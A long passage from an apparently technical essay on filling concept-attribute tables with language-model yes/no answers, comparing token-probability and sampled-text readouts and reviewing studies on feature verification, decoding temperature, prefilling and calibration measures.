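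The usual solution is to collect the columns from lists and then fill the cells with yes-or-no questions. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, researchers asked GPT-3 five times to list the features of each of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, at a temperature of 0.7 so that the lists would differ. They split the replies into single features, turning "has a long neck" into "has neck" and "has long neck". The yes-or-no questions then raised the average number of features per item from about 26 to about 262.

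Splitting the features also exposes some mistakes without any human data. "Has long neck" implies "has neck", so if an item has a cross in the first column and a blank in the second, at least one of the two cells is wrong.

Other mistakes are easy to find. GPT-3's list for an anvil included "have wings". *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* (Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers, 2023) reports that GPT-3 answered that alligators are not green but can be used to suck up dust. GPT-3's table also had suspiciously many crosses. If every feature applied to all the tools and none of the animals, or the reverse, the table would be 50% full. GPT-3's was 45% full, although many of its features, such as being able to change colour, should apply to only a few items. Either a large share of the features were very general or GPT-3 answered yes too readily.

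### Whether different questions lead to the same structure

The main purpose of the GPT-3 study was to find out whether different tasks reveal the same relations between concepts. The researchers compared three tasks: listing and verifying features, choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and rating the similarity of two words on a scale from 1 to 7. From each task they built a map in which similar items lie close together. They then rotated and rescaled the maps to fit each other as well as possible and computed how much of the variation in one matched the other.

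| Maps compared | Humans | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| verified features and word choices | 96% | 72% |
| verified features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| word choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human results agreed closely even though Dutch-speaking students in Belgium provided the features and English-speaking workers in the United States did the other two tasks. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers.

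The results support a narrower conclusion, because GPT-3's verified features and its word choices matched each other as well as the least similar pair of human maps did, and both of its poor results involve the rating scale. The table of yes-or-no answers was also the most human-like of GPT-3's results, accounting for 78 to 89% of the variation in the three human maps. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the human maps pool many people's judgments, which averages out individual errors. When the researchers had some models reason before answering, the models' maps moved closer to the human ones, but agreement between tasks improved for only some of the models.

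Similar maps also don't guarantee similar lattices. A map summarises hundreds of features per item, so a few wrong cells barely change it, but a single wrong cell can break a rule in a lattice.

Later work on newer models is more favourable. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had models derive concepts from descriptions and concluded that learning to predict text can be enough to produce human-like representations of concepts. This is evidence about the models' representations, but it doesn't show whether a current model would give the same structure in all three tasks.

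### Hits, false alarms and d′

To find out how many of a model's crosses are wrong, researchers compare its table with one that people have filled in. The hit rate is the share of true cells in which the model also puts a cross. The false-alarm rate is the share of false cells in which it puts one. Psychologists combine the two into a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

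The function z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a share of 0.5 into 0, a share of 0.84 into about 1 and a share of 0.16 into about −1. d′ is 0 when a model outputs yes equally often for true and false pairings, and it grows as the model separates them better.

d′ is designed to exclude how readily a model says yes. The three invented models below all have a d′ of about 2. The last column shows how many crosses each model would put in a table of 1,000 cells, 100 of which are true.

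| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct crosses + false crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 50 + 18 |
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 84 + 144 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 98 + 450 |

These tables would produce very different lattices, so anyone who wants to extract concepts needs to know both rates as well as d′.

*Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* reports all three. The researchers took 129 animals and 166 artifacts from an existing human dataset, the Leuven norms, and asked Flan-T5 XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, about every feature for every item. The prompt began with two worked examples about a book and asked for "True" or "False". There were 597,670 cells, and the researchers counted a cell as true if all four human raters had accepted it and as false otherwise.

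| Part of the table | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all cells | 0.76 | 0.10 | 2.11 |
| animals only | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.48 |
| artifacts only | 0.77 | 0.11 | 2.10 |

The figures have two minor discrepancies. An appendix gives slightly better results for artifacts, with a hit rate of 0.81 and a d′ of 2.20. For the animal rates, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.40 instead of 1.48, perhaps because the researchers averaged d′ over individual animals.

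The false-alarm rate of 0.19 is the most worrying number for someone building a lattice of animals. If 10% of the cells were true, 1,000 cells would contain 70 correct crosses and 171 false ones. Some of the false alarms come from the strict standard, which counted a feature as false even if three of the four raters accepted it. But when the researchers counted a feature as true if any rater accepted it, the false-alarm rate fell only to 0.13, and the hit rate fell to 0.48.

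The human answers contain mistakes too. According to them, a dog cannot become dirty and the property "not eaten" does not apply to a car, while Flan-T5 gave the sensible answer in both cases. The researchers cite two of the model's answers as clear failures, that a horse does not have eyes and that a rooster does not lay eggs. The first is a failure, but the second is right, at least on a literal reading, because a rooster is a male chicken. The raters may have been thinking of chickens in general, just as the animal table gives the eagle a cross for laying eggs although only females do. Some of the measured errors are therefore disagreements about what the question means.

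The researchers also used the tables to predict which of two words people would find more similar to a third. The human table did better when both words were close to the third, and Flan-T5's did better when both were distant. This makes sense because people had never judged animals on the features of artifacts, or artifacts on the features of animals, and they rarely list features that almost everything shares.

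Mukherjee and colleagues tried to repair such a table with a method that learns from human data which features tend to occur together, then adjusts the model's answers about a new item to fit those patterns. The method raised d′ for both animals and tools, and it still helped when they withheld up to 70% of the human data. But it could be risky for a lattice, where exceptions matter. An animal with feathers, a beak and wings usually flies, so the method might wrongly give the penguin a cross for flying.

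### The feature norms for 786 concepts

The GPT-3 and Flan-T5 studies are now mainly of historical interest. The same laboratory later produced a much larger table, published as *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, and tested the models against human answers before using them. The objects range from general ("animal", "vehicle") to specific ("robin", "trout"). Fifty people listed about 25,000 features for them. The researchers merged near-duplicates such as "is furry" and "feels furry", then drew a random sample of about 8,200 features for the table's columns.

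They then collected judgments from 556 participants, with at least five for each of 10,545 object-feature pairs. Participants were told to accept a feature that is sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog, and could skip an unfamiliar object or a feature that made no sense. The models were asked only for a one-word answer on whether the feature was true of the object, without that guidance or the option to skip.

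People disagreed about roughly 40% of the pairings. The researchers set these aside, since either answer from a model would match at least one person, and used the 6,122 unanimous pairings as the standard. They tested GPT-4o and seven open models, each with and without two worked examples:

- GPT-4o with examples had the highest d′ of any single model.
- Flan-T5 XXL with examples was the best open model and did better than GPT-4o without examples, although it said "true" too often.
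- Having GPT-4o check every "true" from an open model, and keeping the cross only if both agreed, raised d′ for all the open models. The best combinations beat GPT-4o alone.

The last result makes sense because an open model's false cross remains only if GPT-4o makes the same mistake. But the check can't add a cross that the open model missed, because GPT-4o doesn't check the "false" answers.

The researchers chose Flan-T5 XXL with GPT-4o as the checker. The full table has 6,436,554 cells, and they used the two models on every cell the human lists had left empty. Flan-T5 answered "true" for 534,010 of those empty cells. In the finished table, each object has about 700 features on average, compared with about 20 in the human lists. The share of features that belong to only one object fell from 78% to 5%. This matters for a lattice because a feature that only one object has can't define a broader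 category.

The published counts of 534,010 crosses from Flan-T5 and roughly 16,000 from the human lists add up to about 700 per object, which is already the average in the finished table. Either GPT-4o confirmed nearly everything in its check, or the two figures describe different stages of the work.

The researchers report a d′ above 3.0 for their method, much better than Flan-T5's result in the earlier study. But this figure applies to pairings on which everyone agreed, and the disputed ones are probably harder. In a table this size, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 60,000 false crosses, or roughly 75 per object. The researchers acknowledge that false positives may account for some of the added features.

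They also tested the table on human judgments of similarity, using 1,424 sets of three words for which the new table and the human lists made opposite predictions. For example, the new table placed "accordion" closer to "flute" than to "geyser", and the human lists did the reverse. The answers of 31 students agreed with the new table 86.2% of the time and with FastText, a standard set of word embeddings, 60.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the added features are mostly sensible, though the human lists were a weak competitor because they had so few features in common. The test provides little evidence about implications, because similarity depends on hundreds of features at once.

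The finished table combines human lists, Flan-T5's answers and GPT-4o's corrections. It probably describes the world better than a table from Flan-T5 alone would, but it doesn't show any one model's own categories. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-4o categorises things would have to fill every cell from GPT-4o's answers and leave its mistakes uncorrected.

### Checks on newer models

A cross can stand for different kinds of connection between a thing and a property. Airplanes have wings because of what they are, but carrying passengers is just something most of them do. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) tested whether models' truth judgments reflect this difference after controlling for how common each property is. GPT-4's judgments still clearly predicted the kind of property, and GPT-3.5's barely did. A "yes" would put the same cross in both cells,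 so a researcher who cares about the difference has to ask about it in a separate column.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared listing with verification in more recent models. In one test, a model lists properties that a concept reliably has, and the same model then answers yes or no to whether the concept reliably has all of them. The score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and ten models averaged 0.77. If chance is one half, as in other yes-or-no tests, the models accepted their own lists about 88% of the time. Each question covers a whole list, so agreement on single cells is probably higher. For example, if each list has five independent properties, a model that accepts each property 97.5% of the time would accept 88% of the lists.

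GPT-5 scored 0.59, GPT-5.2 0.68, Claude Opus 4.5 0.82 and Mistral Large 1.00. The standard errors for the first three are 0.11 or 0.12, so small differences mean little. Mistral Large's score may partly reflect a tendency to approve whatever it is shown. When asked to write an invalid example of a concept and then judge it, Mistral Large recognised its own example as invalid less often than chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to agree.

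A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In a medical part of the study, models whose answers agreed with each other more often also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified, even after accounting for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This pattern held across models but did not predict which concepts a given model would get wrong. Agreement between a model's list and its later "yes" can therefore show that a cell is stable in the model's output, but checking whether the cell is correct requires human answers or another outside source.

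## When the two readouts agree and when they diverge

In the invented penguin example, with the same model and prompt, the probability readout gives a yes-probability of 0.40 and leaves the "flies" cell blank, while greedy decoding produces "Yes" and fills it. The two readouts measure the same thing in one simple case, and each departure from that case can make them disagree.

### One-word answers at temperature 1

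Suppose the model can reply only "yes" or "no" and a program draws each reply at temperature 1. The chance of a "yes" on any draw is then the yes-probability, so the yes-frequency approaches the yes-probability as the number of draws grows.

A researcher can impose this restriction on an ordinary model by dropping every reply that doesn't begin with "yes" or "no". On average, six of 20 replies about the penguin begin with "yes" and nine with "no", so the yes-frequency among the remaining replies is 6/15, or 0.40, which matches the yes-probability.

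Only sampling noise now separates the two numbers. With n usable replies and a yes-probability of p, the standard error of the yes-frequency is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For the penguin, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 usable replies, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 2,400. The noise can also change the cell. A single reply gives a cross 40% of the time, while a majority vote over 20 replies gives a cross about 13% of the time and a tie another 12%. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how language models misgender people, includes a similar calculation for pronouns, where the chance of a disagreement depends on how dominant the most probable next word is.

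Sampling also hides small probabilities. If the yes-probability is 0.01, 20 replies contain no "yes" 82% of the time, and the researcher then can't tell this cell from one where the probability is a thousand times smaller. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick when they have a free choice, avoided this problem by computing the probability of every possible answer. It included the probability that the answer stops after the number, since a reply that starts with "3" might continue to "30". The same precaution can matter for a cell, because "No" can be the start of "No doubt they can."

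### Temperature and spelling

Changing the temperature changes the yes-frequency. For two tokens, the temperature formula reduces to a rule about odds:

odds of "yes" at temperature T = (odds of "yes" at temperature 1)^(1/T)

A yes-probability of 0.40 means odds of 0.40/0.60, or 2/3. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 4/9, which lowers the probability to about 0.31. Greedy decoding lowers it to 0. The researcher can recover the original odds by raising the observed odds to the power of the temperature, unless every reply was the same.

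With only two tokens, changing the temperature never moves a cell across a threshold of 0.5. But the model's answers about the penguin come in four spellings, and temperature acts on each one separately. The table below compares the two cases, counting only replies that begin with a form of "yes" or "no".

| Temperature | Two tokens, 0.40 and 0.60 | The penguin's four spellings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
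| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| greedy | 0 | 1 |

The penguin's cell gets a cross below a temperature of about 0.3, because lower temperatures favour the most probable token, the capitalised "Yes".

To predict sampled answers at temperature 1, researchers should add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings. To predict the greedy answer, they should compare the most probable form of "yes" with the most probable form of "no". Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, recommend this comparison for models that answer questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" The comparison always matches the greedy answer if the most probable token is a form of "yes" or "no".

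On four of the five models tested, with 9,000 questions each, the scores from token probabilities and from generated text were identical to four decimal places. The fifth, InstructBLIP, didn't begin its text with the answer, so the program that searched the text for "yes" or "no" found the wrong word, and the resulting score was no better than always answering yes. The token probabilities gave a more sensible result for this model.

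The study also shows that looking up the wrong spellings can make the two readouts disagree. One rule compared lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space, spellings that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced in its 9,000 answers. On the hardest third of the questions, this rule classified 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes", and the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.76. A disagreement between the readouts can therefore be a lookup error, so it's worth checking which tokens the model produces before looking for a deeper explanation.

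High temperatures cause a different problem when the program can draw any token in the vocabulary, because they can move nearly all the probability to thousands of unlikely tokens. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The capital of France is". The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.50 at temperature 1 to 0.0003 at temperature 5, and that of the second most likely word, "a", falls from 0.19 to 0.0003. A researcher who sampled cell answers at such a temperature would have to throw almost all of them away.

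Many programs also cut off the unlikely end of the distribution. A common method, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen value, such as 0.95, and never draws the rest. If "no" has a probability of 0.96 and "yes" has 0.04, the program never draws "yes", so the yes-frequency is 0 instead of 0.04. The overall effect can be small. In the study of number choices, a cut-off of 0.95 added a median of 0.035 to the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how uneven the choices were.

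### Answers in free text

The yes-probability leaves out replies that begin with a word other than "yes" or "no", while people who read the sampled answers count them. For the penguin, these replies have a total probability of 0.25. Suppose nearly all of them are denials, such as "Penguins are flightless birds", with a probability of 0.24 for denials and 0.01 for affirmations. If every reply that begins with "yes" or "no" keeps to that answer, the share of affirming texts is 0.30 + 0.01, or 0.31, while the yes-probability is still 0.40.

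The two would match only if the other openings split in the same proportion as the direct answers, with 0.10 affirming and 0.15 denying. There is no general reason to expect this, since a model might open with "yes" when the answer is simple and with an explanation when it has to correct a false assumption. Depending on how the other openings end, the share of affirming texts could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.55, a range that spans the threshold.

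*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. In first-token misalignment, the reply opens with a word that isn't one of the options, as in "I believe the answer is A". In first-token misinterpretation, the first token looks like an option but has another function, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Misinterpretation is harder to detect because the options can have a high total probability even though the reading is wrong.

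### First tokens against written answers

Two studies from 2024 measured how often this happens in multiple-choice tests. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They took the most probable option letter at the start of the reply as the token answer, and trained a classifier to read the written answers. The classifier reached 99% accuracy on their test data, compared with 55% for a simple search for option letters.

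On 414 survey questions about public issues, the token answer and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained a large part of the mismatch, since the smallest model refused to answer about half the questions, but many mismatches did not involve refusals. Telling the models more firmly to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch, but including an example reply in the prompt could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's token answer was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

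The models also mismatched on MMLU.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The last row matters most for someone building a lattice. Mixtral's two accuracy scores are almost the same, yet 9% of its answers differ between the readouts. At that rate, one or two of the 16 cells in the animal table would change with the readout, though the rate for yes-or-no questions about animals could be quite different.

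Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, then tested which readout gave more stable answers when the prompt changed. They gave four models MMLU questions with typos, swapped words, reordered options or extra options. The table shows the entropy of the answers across versions of a question, which is 0 if the answer never changes.

| Model | Mismatch | Typos: token / text | Reordered options: token / text |
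|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly more stable than token probabilities for the three models with high mismatch rates, and about equally stable for Mistral. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should look at the text whenever they don't know the mismatch rate.

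Part of the problem was that the chosen letter wasn't the first token, because Llama 2 models start their replies with a space token and Gemma usually starts with "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead made the token answers slightly more stable, but the written answers were still more stable.

These models are now old, but age alone doesn't explain the mismatches. LLaVA-1.5 is built on a descendant of Llama 2, yet in Jayakumar and Thilak's test its token probabilities and its text gave identical scores, and every reply opened with "Yes" or "No". The mismatch rate seems to depend less on the model's age than on whether the reply opens with the answer, which a researcher can check for any model and prompt.

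### When the options have almost no probability

Newer models can still fail this check badly. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly after seeing only a short note. The models were told to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, but the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D.

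In 120 trials, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was one of those letters 118 times. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing each number's probability by that total still produces a normal-looking forecast, however small the total is. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating the cases the reader would get right from the others. When Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction, all three models stopped opening with a letter.

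Something similar could happen in an object-attribute table if the prompt quotes a quiz question or a passage that contains instructions. The total probability of "yes" and "no" would reveal the problem, even without correct answers to compare against.

A common fix is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply. When Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median probability of the permitted numbers rose above one half in all nine models they tested. The forecasts of the three Qwen3 models also improved, ranking a correct case above an incorrect one 62% of the time, up from 49%, where 50% is chance.

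Prefilling doesn't always work. In the study of number choices, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a valid number a probability below 0.0001 even with a prefilled opening. Even when prefilling works, it changes what the cell measures. If the researcher starts the reply to the penguin question with "The answer is", the yes-probability describes only replies that begin with those words. The model may rarely begin that way without the prefill, so this probability need not match either the 0.40 or the 0.31.

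The ratio between the options can be useful even when their combined probability is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues had Qwen3 models judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 0.00000005, yet their normalised probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time. The low total was a good reason to check the readout, but judging its usefulness required comparing it with the correct answers.

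### Reasoning before the answer

If the model reasons first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it has just written. The overall probability of "yes" is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might produce:

P(yes) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(yes after r)

Suppose 30% of the model's reasoning texts about the penguin conclude that it can fly and 70% conclude that it can't. The probability of "yes" after a text is 0.99 if the text concludes that the penguin can fly and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the average over all the texts is about 0.30. But a researcher who samples one text and looks up the probability after it will get 0.99 or 0.01, and can't tell from either number that the model often reaches the opposite conclusion.

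The researcher therefore has to sample many reasoning texts with either readout, so the probability readout loses its main advantage, an exact value from a single run of the model. Averaging the probabilities after 20 texts is barely more precise than counting the 20 answers. In this example, it improves precision about as much as sampling one extra text would.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested how closely the final answer follows the reasoning. They had three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice commonsense questions and judge whether requests were safe, sampling 64 replies to each question at temperature 1. Depending on the model and task, the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6 to 99.9% of the replies, whether or not it was correct.

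They then took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched its answer to match the new reasoning in 92 to 100% of cases and was still nearly certain. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the answer token only restates the answer reached in the text before it and doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty about the question.

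The experiment strongly supports the first half of that conclusion. If the borrowed text ends by naming an option, the model does little more than repeat it. The evidence on uncertainty is less complete. A model's uncertainty could still show in how often its reasoning texts disagree, which the swap doesn't measure, and the models were fairly small. When filling cells, though, a researcher should treat a probability of 0.99 after one reasoning text as a single sampled answer, because it is close to one.

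### How sharply models commit to a token

The first token of a reasoning text isn't informative about the answer either. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied how models begin their solutions to mathematics problems, usually with words such as "First" or "Let". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.65 and its twentieth most probable about 0.00001. When Kim and No forced the model to start with the twentieth, it still solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the most probable.

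The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening, while the base version spread it more widely. In other models, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers further sharpened the distribution over openings. A sharp first-token distribution can therefore reflect a stylistic habit that training has strengthened.

Some models concentrate their probability just as sharply when the first token is the answer. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 1,000 MMLU questions with only the option. Qwen2.5 usually put nearly all its probability on one option, while Mistral-Small spread it more. Raising the temperature had less effect on the sharper models. Post-training may be partly responsible for the sharpness. It can also leave a model overconfident, as *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports for instruction-tuned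 Gemma models.

If a model is this sharp, the two readouts will agree on almost every cross, but the yes-frequency will be 0 or 1 nearly everywhere, so only the probabilities can rank one near-certain cell above another.

Explicit instructions don't necessarily make the answers more varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4o to choose among options with given probabilities, calling it 200 times for each instruction at temperature 1. On five different targets, at least 98% of the calls gave the same answer. The model gave A when told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and B when the numbers were reversed, so it evidently used the instruction, but only to find the most likely option.

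The gap between the two highest logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. By the odds rule, a gap of 14 would produce a 70/30 split only at a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. With the same gap at temperature 1, the less likely option would appear about once in a million calls.

Gu and colleagues got a different result when they asked for a long list of numbers in a single reply. One of their targets was 70% twos and 10% each of ones, threes and fours. GPT-4o's lists missed the requested shares by an average of 9 percentage points per number on this target, but by only 1 point on a more even one. For all eight models tested, the shares in the list were within about 4 points of the average token probabilities. This is expected, because the program drew the numbers from those probabilities.

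The two studies probably differ because of the list format. Separate calls all start from the same prompt, but in a list each number can depend on the ones already written. Some models in Gu and colleagues' test put nearly all their probability on a single number at each step and still produced a reasonable mixture overall. Gu and colleagues checked whether these models were compensating for numbers that had appeared too rarely and found almost no sign of it, so how they produce the mixture remains unclear.

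A researcher who wants a yes-frequency for the penguin should therefore ask the question in 20 separate calls. If the model gave all 20 answers in one reply, they would depend on each other, and the share of "yes" could differ greatly from the yes-probability. Asking the model how often it would say yes could also be misleading, since GPT-4o's answers didn't follow even the percentages in its prompt.

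## Whether the probabilities are calibrated, and to what

In the invented example, the penguin's "flies" cell has a yes-probability of 0.40. One cell can't show whether that value is calibrated, because a penguin either flies or doesn't. But a researcher can collect all the cells with values near 0.40 and count how often the predicted outcome occurs. If it occurs about 40% of the time, and other values match in the same way, the model is calibrated. Which outcome to count depends on the purpose of the table.

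### Truth and behaviour

If a table describes animals, about 40% of the cells near 0.40 should be true. If it describes what the model believes, the values should predict the model's answers to other questions on the same subject, such as whether a penguin could escape from a yard with high walls. For cells near 0.40, about 40% of those answers should treat the attribute as present, whether or not the animal has it.

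A model can meet one of these targets and miss the other. Suppose a model gives "Do bats lay eggs?" a yes-probability of 0.97 and also writes that bats sit on nests and that young bats hatch. The 0.97 is factually wrong, but it accurately reflects what the model seems to believe. Another model might have values that match the truth across the whole table, yet give 0.80 both to "Can eagles fly?" and to "Are eagles unable to fly?", which would make its values a poor guide to any stable belief.

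Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training and evaluation neglect consistency between answers because they score each answer separately. Researchers can often check consistency without knowing the correct answers. For example, they could ask a model whether bats lay eggs and whether bats bear live young, and see whether the two yes-probabilities add up to roughly 1. But a model can meet many consistency requirements with useless answers, so Pres and colleagues want to train for consistency alongside the usual objectives.

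*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes a similar view of a model's internal states. It proposes four criteria for calling one a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model's behaviour draws on the state. It argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient, partly because many internal structures would be roughly coherent.

A model's behavior can also be used to test whether it acts on the probabilities it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes an experiment that records a model's stated probability, its action and the true state. If the stated probability reflects all the information the action relies on, then also knowing the action shouldn't improve a prediction of the true state. An improvement would mean that the model acted on information missing from its stated probability.

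Smolin and Wilder told models to act only above a given probability, then estimated the degree of belief at which each model acted half the time. The strongest model came closest to following the instruction. So even if a model's probabilities rank cases well, its decisions may not switch at the probability the researcher expects. In a table of beliefs, the 0.5 cutoff is a convention, and a model might start treating an animal as a flier at 0.3 or 0.7.

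### Two measures of error

Most published work on calibration is about truth. The usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins of similar value and compares each bin's average value with the share of its predictions that are true:

ECE = Σ (cells in bin / all cells) × |share true in bin − average value in bin|

Here is an invented table of 200 cells whose values fall into two groups.

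| Yes-probability | Cells | True cells | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |

Each group contains half the cells, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.10. The model's probability of "yes" is too high in both groups, so it leans toward "yes".

Many studies use the model's confidence in its chosen answer instead of the yes-probability. A cell at 0.10 is then a "no" with a confidence of 0.90, and such answers are right 95% of the time. If both groups land in the same bin, the average confidence is 0.925 and the accuracy is 0.875. The ECE is then 0.05, half the value for the yes-probability, because the overconfident crosses and the underconfident blanks partly cancel out. ECE figures from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies computed them differently.

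Another weakness of ECE is that a predictor can bring it close to zero by giving the overall average every time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. In the invented table, 85 of the 200 cells are true, so putting 0.425 in every cell would give an ECE of 0 but no information about any particular animal.

The Brier score doesn't reward this. It is the average squared difference between the value p of a cell and the truth y, which is 1 for a true cell and 0 for a false one:

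Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The 200 cells have a Brier score of 0.116. Giving every cell a probability of 0.425, the overall share of true cells, would raise the score to 0.244. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.10 with 0.05 removes the calibration error but lowers the score only to 0.104. The remaining error arises because 20 of the high-probability cells are false and five of the low-probability cells are true, and the model gave these cells the same probabilities as the others in their group.

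A third measure, AUROC, measures only ranking. For a table, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true cell has a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.88 for the 200 cells, where 0.5 would be chance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for people who have to decide whether to trust an answer. For a table of crosses and blanks, ranking probably matters more, because a researcher can correct a badly placed threshold but can't fix a bad ranking by moving the threshold.

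### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a model to predict text and then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Early studies found that pretrained models were well calibrated on questions with one-token answers. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that post-training with human feedback made calibration worse.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how pretraining could produce calibration. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the actual text. If answers that a model gives with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them would reduce the penalty, and training should find such an easy improvement. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain,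 but it assumes that training finds them all. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, uses the same penalty. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, do not.

More recent measurements confirm the early pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It ran each model in three setups: the pretrained version, the instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned version with its chat template, which separates the user's text from the model's. It measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters.

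| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat template | Accuracy, pretrained → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% → 74% |

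Tuning raised the ECE by 0.13 on average and the chat template raised it by another 0.03, although both made the models more accurate. After tuning, the larger model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one. The paper describes its calibration figures as averages over all four options, but a model with 58% accuracy could not have a Brier score of 0.42 when averaged that way, as reported for the tuned Gemma 3 4B. The figures probably refer to the chosen answer only. If so, this model was almost fully confident in nearly every answer, though about four in ten were wrong.

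In a second experiment, which was closer to filling a table, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models the four options one at a time, asked whether each was correct, and took the probability of "true". The ECE of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.02 before tuning to 0.65 in the chat version. Only a quarter of the options are correct, so the tuned model's average probability of "true" was probably about 0.90, and a table filled this way would have a cross in almost every cell.

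The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.02, but its probabilities hardly separated right options from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.188, the same as it would have scored by answering 0.25 every time. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE of 0.03 but a Brier score of 0.099, so its probabilities were informative as well as calibrated.

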